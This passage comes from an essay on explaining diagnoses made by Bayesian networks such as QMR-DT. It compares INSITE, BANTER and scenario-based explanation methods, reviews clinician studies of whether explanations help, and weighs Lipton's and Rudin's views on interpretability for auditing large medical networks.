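The sum runs over the states of the disease, present and absent. In the example, g has an impact of 0.90 on disease A, because removing it would raise the probability of A from 2.6 to 65 percent. Removing f would lower the probability only to 2.0 percent, so f has an impact of 0.001.

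*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes the rest of INSITE's method. The user sets the smallest change in probability that matters to her, and the program ignores findings with a smaller effect. It then marks a finding as conflicting if removing it moves the probability in the opposite direction from removing all the findings. Finally, it looks for the paths that carry the evidence to the disease. It discards a path if any node on it has barely changed, and tests the remaining paths by removing arrows.

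A later program, BANTER, measures each finding on its own against the prior. For disease A, it would reach the opposite conclusion about which finding matters:

| Finding | Probability of A with this finding alone | Probability of A with this finding removed |
|---|---|---|
| f | 65 percent | 2.0 percent |
| g | 2.0 percent | 65 percent |

BANTER's method would pick out f, and INSITE's would pick out g. Both calculations are right, but a doctor who saw only one of them would not learn that f first raised A and g then lowered it.

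Removing one finding at a time can also miss the explanation. Suppose B causes a third finding, h, with the same strength and leak as g, and the patient has all three findings. The probability of A is 2.4 percent. Removing either g or h raises it only to 2.6 percent, so neither seems to matter, but removing both raises it to 65 percent.

A program has to remove findings in combination to detect interactions between them. Eighteen findings form a manageable 153 pairs, but more than 262,000 combinations of all sizes. Kyrimi and colleagues wanted explanations fast enough for an emergency department, so they removed only one finding at a time and accepted the risk of missing interactions.

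Lacave and Díez note that INSITE works with any inference algorithm, but it must compute a new posterior for each finding it removes. The teaching cases had about 38 findings each, counting both positive and negative ones. The original simulation took 94 minutes per run, so repeating it without each finding in turn would have taken about 60 hours per case. A modern computer running Quickscore could compute these posteriors in seconds. For a conference case with 36 positive findings, however, each removal would still take about an hour.

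Approximate answers also make it harder to tell how much a finding mattered. If two identical runs can differ by five percentage points, a five-point change after removing a finding may be only sampling error. A program could avoid new runs by rescoring the sets of diseases it has already drawn. But self-importance sampling concentrates on diseases that explain all the findings. In the example, it would mostly draw B and rarely A alone, although A alone is the most probable explanation once g is removed.

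### Comparing stories

When Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about problems like Harry's sneeze, the subjects hardly ever used numbers. Some traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next. More often, they made up one or more complete stories that fitted the clues and judged which was more plausible. Henrion and Druzdzel based an explanation method on each of these ways of reasoning.

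To produce the stories, their program finds the most probable complete scenarios and prints them with their probabilities. When the only evidence is that Harry sneezed, it lists a cold with no cat (47 percent) and a cat that set off his allergy with no cold (48 percent). It groups the less likely scenarios together, then prints the explanation that a cold and a cat are both improbable to begin with, so the two stories are about equally likely.

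This method explains the case of diseases A and B very clearly:

| Scenario | Probability given f and g |
|---|---|
| B only | 97.3 percent |
| A and B | 2.4 percent |
| A only | 0.2 percent |

A doctor can see at once that B has displaced A, and can use the additive weights to check why "B only" ranks above "A only".

Scenarios work less well when the probability is spread over many diseases. Suppose a patient could have any of 20 diseases, each with an independent 10 percent chance. The most probable scenario is that she has none of them, but its probability is only 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A program that prints the top few scenarios would leave most of the probability under "other". Henrion and Druzdzel also warn that probability alone may be the wrong way to choose scenarios in medicine, because an unlikely but fatal one may deserve a place on the list.

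The random simulation in QMR-DT already draws complete sets of diseases, so a program could keep the most probable ones it draws and show them as scenarios. However, the simulation might miss the most probable set overall.

Henrion and Druzdzel's other method traces only the direction of each effect. For example, the finding g makes B more likely, and B could explain f instead of A, so g makes A less likely. This is easy to follow, but the doctor can't tell whether the probability of A fell from 65 percent to 2.6 percent or only to 64 percent.

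The method as they describe it also requires a network without loops, and QMR-DT has many. Suppose A can also cause g, with a strength of 0.20. Then g supports A directly but also counts against it by supporting its rival. Lacave and Díez explain that the combined direction of such positive and negative effects is often "unknown". The full calculation gives A a probability of 35 percent. Later researchers resolved some of these conflicts by labelling each effect as strong or weak.

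Comparing complete sets of diseases is probably the best of these methods for a network like QMR-DT, because the comparison stays exact for any number of diseases. The others either require computing many new posteriors or lose too much information. Lacave and Díez concluded in 2002 that no existing method was satisfactory for its users. None was adapted to how much the user already knew, and many had never become working programs.

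### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper (1993) tested INSITE, a program that explains a Bayesian network's conclusions, on six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. The network was ALARM, which has 37 nodes and helps to interpret monitor readings during surgery. Each participant assessed ten written cases, first alone and then with ALARM. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions. An anaesthetist who had not worked on INSITE or ALARM judged whether the participants' diagnoses were correct.

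| Change after using the computer | ALARM only (65 assessments) | ALARM with INSITE (65 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| User added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| User's planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| User's planned actions became less confident | 10 | 4 |

Explanations helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong diagnoses people added. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that users found a correct but surprising conclusion easier to accept once they understood it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their significance levels of 0.01 and 0.03 for the first two rows match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.06, and neither version accounts for each person contributing ten assessments.

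People given explanations also rated ALARM's model as too simple more often, in 24 assessments compared with 14 without explanations. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), although the paper reports it as significant. If it is real, it is the most relevant result for an audit, because the explanations would have helped users see what the network left out.

The study could not test whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the right diagnosis first. Users who just became more willing to agree with the computer would have scored better. Suermondt and Cooper recognised this and asked whether explanations of a wrong conclusion would reveal the error or create false confidence.

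Kyrimi and colleagues used a similar design nearly 30 years later. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten trauma patients for coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly. They then saw a Bayesian network's prediction, and for half the cases they also saw an explanation. The explanation listed the findings that raised or lowered the risk, then showed how those findings affected intermediate states such as injury severity.

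The explanations usually resembled the clinicians' own reasoning. In 71 percent of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician considered important. But the explanations did not significantly increase trust in the prediction (p = 0.82), and the clinicians' planned actions did not change. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw explanations rated the risk higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). The explanations had no such benefit for the other patients.

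Kyrimi and colleagues also selected only cases that the network got right, so their study could not measure error detection. They add that the predictions nearly always matched what these experienced clinicians expected, so an explanation had little chance of changing anyone's mind.

The clinicians' written comments are more informative about auditing than the ratings, because they show that the explanations prompted the kinds of question a reviewer should ask. One clinician asked whether a blood lactate of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy and 4.6 in favour of it. Another asked why blood in the chest was "very important" in the first part of an explanation and only "partially supporting" later. A third thought the weighting suggested a higher risk than the prediction did.

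The third comment points to a real weakness in lists of important findings. In the paper's example, three findings are labelled "very important" reasons for an increased risk, but the patient's probability of coagulopathy is only 11 percent, compared with about 10 percent for an average trauma patient. A clinician who skims the list may worry more than she should.

Most other studies have used people outside medicine. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues asked participants to interpret four kinds of explanation, and remarked that very little was known about how well people understand them. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), 25 people who worked in computer science and engineering chose the explanation that best helped them understand the reasoning in three scenarios, one of which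 involved two causes of the same effect. This measures which explanation people prefer, but people can feel that they understand an argument without being able to find a mistake in it.

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, taught 124 members of the public the basics of Bayesian networks. Explanations significantly improved participants' ratings of understanding and trust, but they often considered the predictions justified even without an explanation. This is slightly worrying for error detection, because people who already accept an unexplained answer have little reason to examine it.

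Health professionals may be harder to impress with explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of AI advice on clinical decisions, explanations did not significantly improve satisfaction, trust or understanding. Less expert participants found the tool more helpful, even without explanations. Less expert users are probably also less able to recognise bad advice.

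### Does size defeat reading?

Supporters of Bayesian networks often claim that clinicians can follow their reasoning. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which pneumonia causes inflammation, which lowers blood pressure. The paper argues that seeing this chain in the graph strengthens a doctor's confidence in the prediction. This is plausible for a short chain, but the graph of QMR-DT has 4,574 nodes.

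Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) lists three things people can mean by calling a model transparent: that each part makes sense by itself, that a person can grasp the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time, or that researchers understand the algorithm that trained it. The third hardly matters for QMR-DT, because people built it mostly by hand. Lipton argues that even simple kinds of model, such as decision trees, become impossible to grasp as a whole if they are large enough, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

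Each part of QMR-DT makes sense by itself, but nobody can grasp the whole. A doctor can understand "this disease causes this finding in 80 percent of patients" without training in probability, and she could check the table for diseases A and B in a few minutes. But with 18 positive findings, Quickscore adds up 262,144 terms, and understanding each link strength doesn't help her see what the terms add up to.

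Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than opaque models with a separate explanation added afterwards. Such an explanation may not describe what the opaque model computes. A method like INSITE largely avoids this problem because it explains a diagnosis using the same numbers that produced it. If a doctor disagrees with a step, she can question and change a particular number.

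Suppose the clinician sees that g lowered the probability of A from 65 to 2.6 percent, and knows from experience that 5 percent of people without B have g. Then the network's leak of 0.001 is far too low. Correcting it to 0.05 raises the probability of A to 13 percent, which may be enough to justify another test. She has fixed a serious error that wasn't on A's profile, without understanding the rest of the network.

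Some practical evidence supports this. Lacave and Díez report that the developers of Hepar II, a liver network, debugged it using the explanation tools in a program called Elvira. Elvira can colour each arrow to show whether the cause makes the effect more or less likely, so an expert can spot an arrow with the wrong colour. Pathfinder's developers also traced many, but not all, of its errors to particular causes.

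Explanations can also expose a false assumption. If a program lists muscle weakness and constipation as two separate reasons to diagnose hyperparathyroidism, a specialist may object that both come from raised calcium. Explanations can also help reveal a missing arrow. In the thyroid case, an explanation would have shown that raised T3 favoured thyroiditis and that the cancer could not account for it. The doctor would still have had to remember that the patient's contraceptive could raise T3, but she would have been considering one finding instead of searching two million possible arrows for gaps.

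Rudin's argument only partly supports QMR-DT. She also favours models with few parts, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Correcting one number in QMR-DT can affect every patient who has the finding. Raising the leak of g, for example, makes B less likely in every patient with g, including those who have B, so someone would have to rerun the test cases before accepting the change.

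Lipton's objection therefore matters most for a reviewer who wants to approve the whole network in advance, while Rudin's argument is stronger for a doctor investigating one suspicious answer. However, if QMR-DT ranks a plausible but wrong disease first, the doctor may not suspect an error and may never ask for an explanation.
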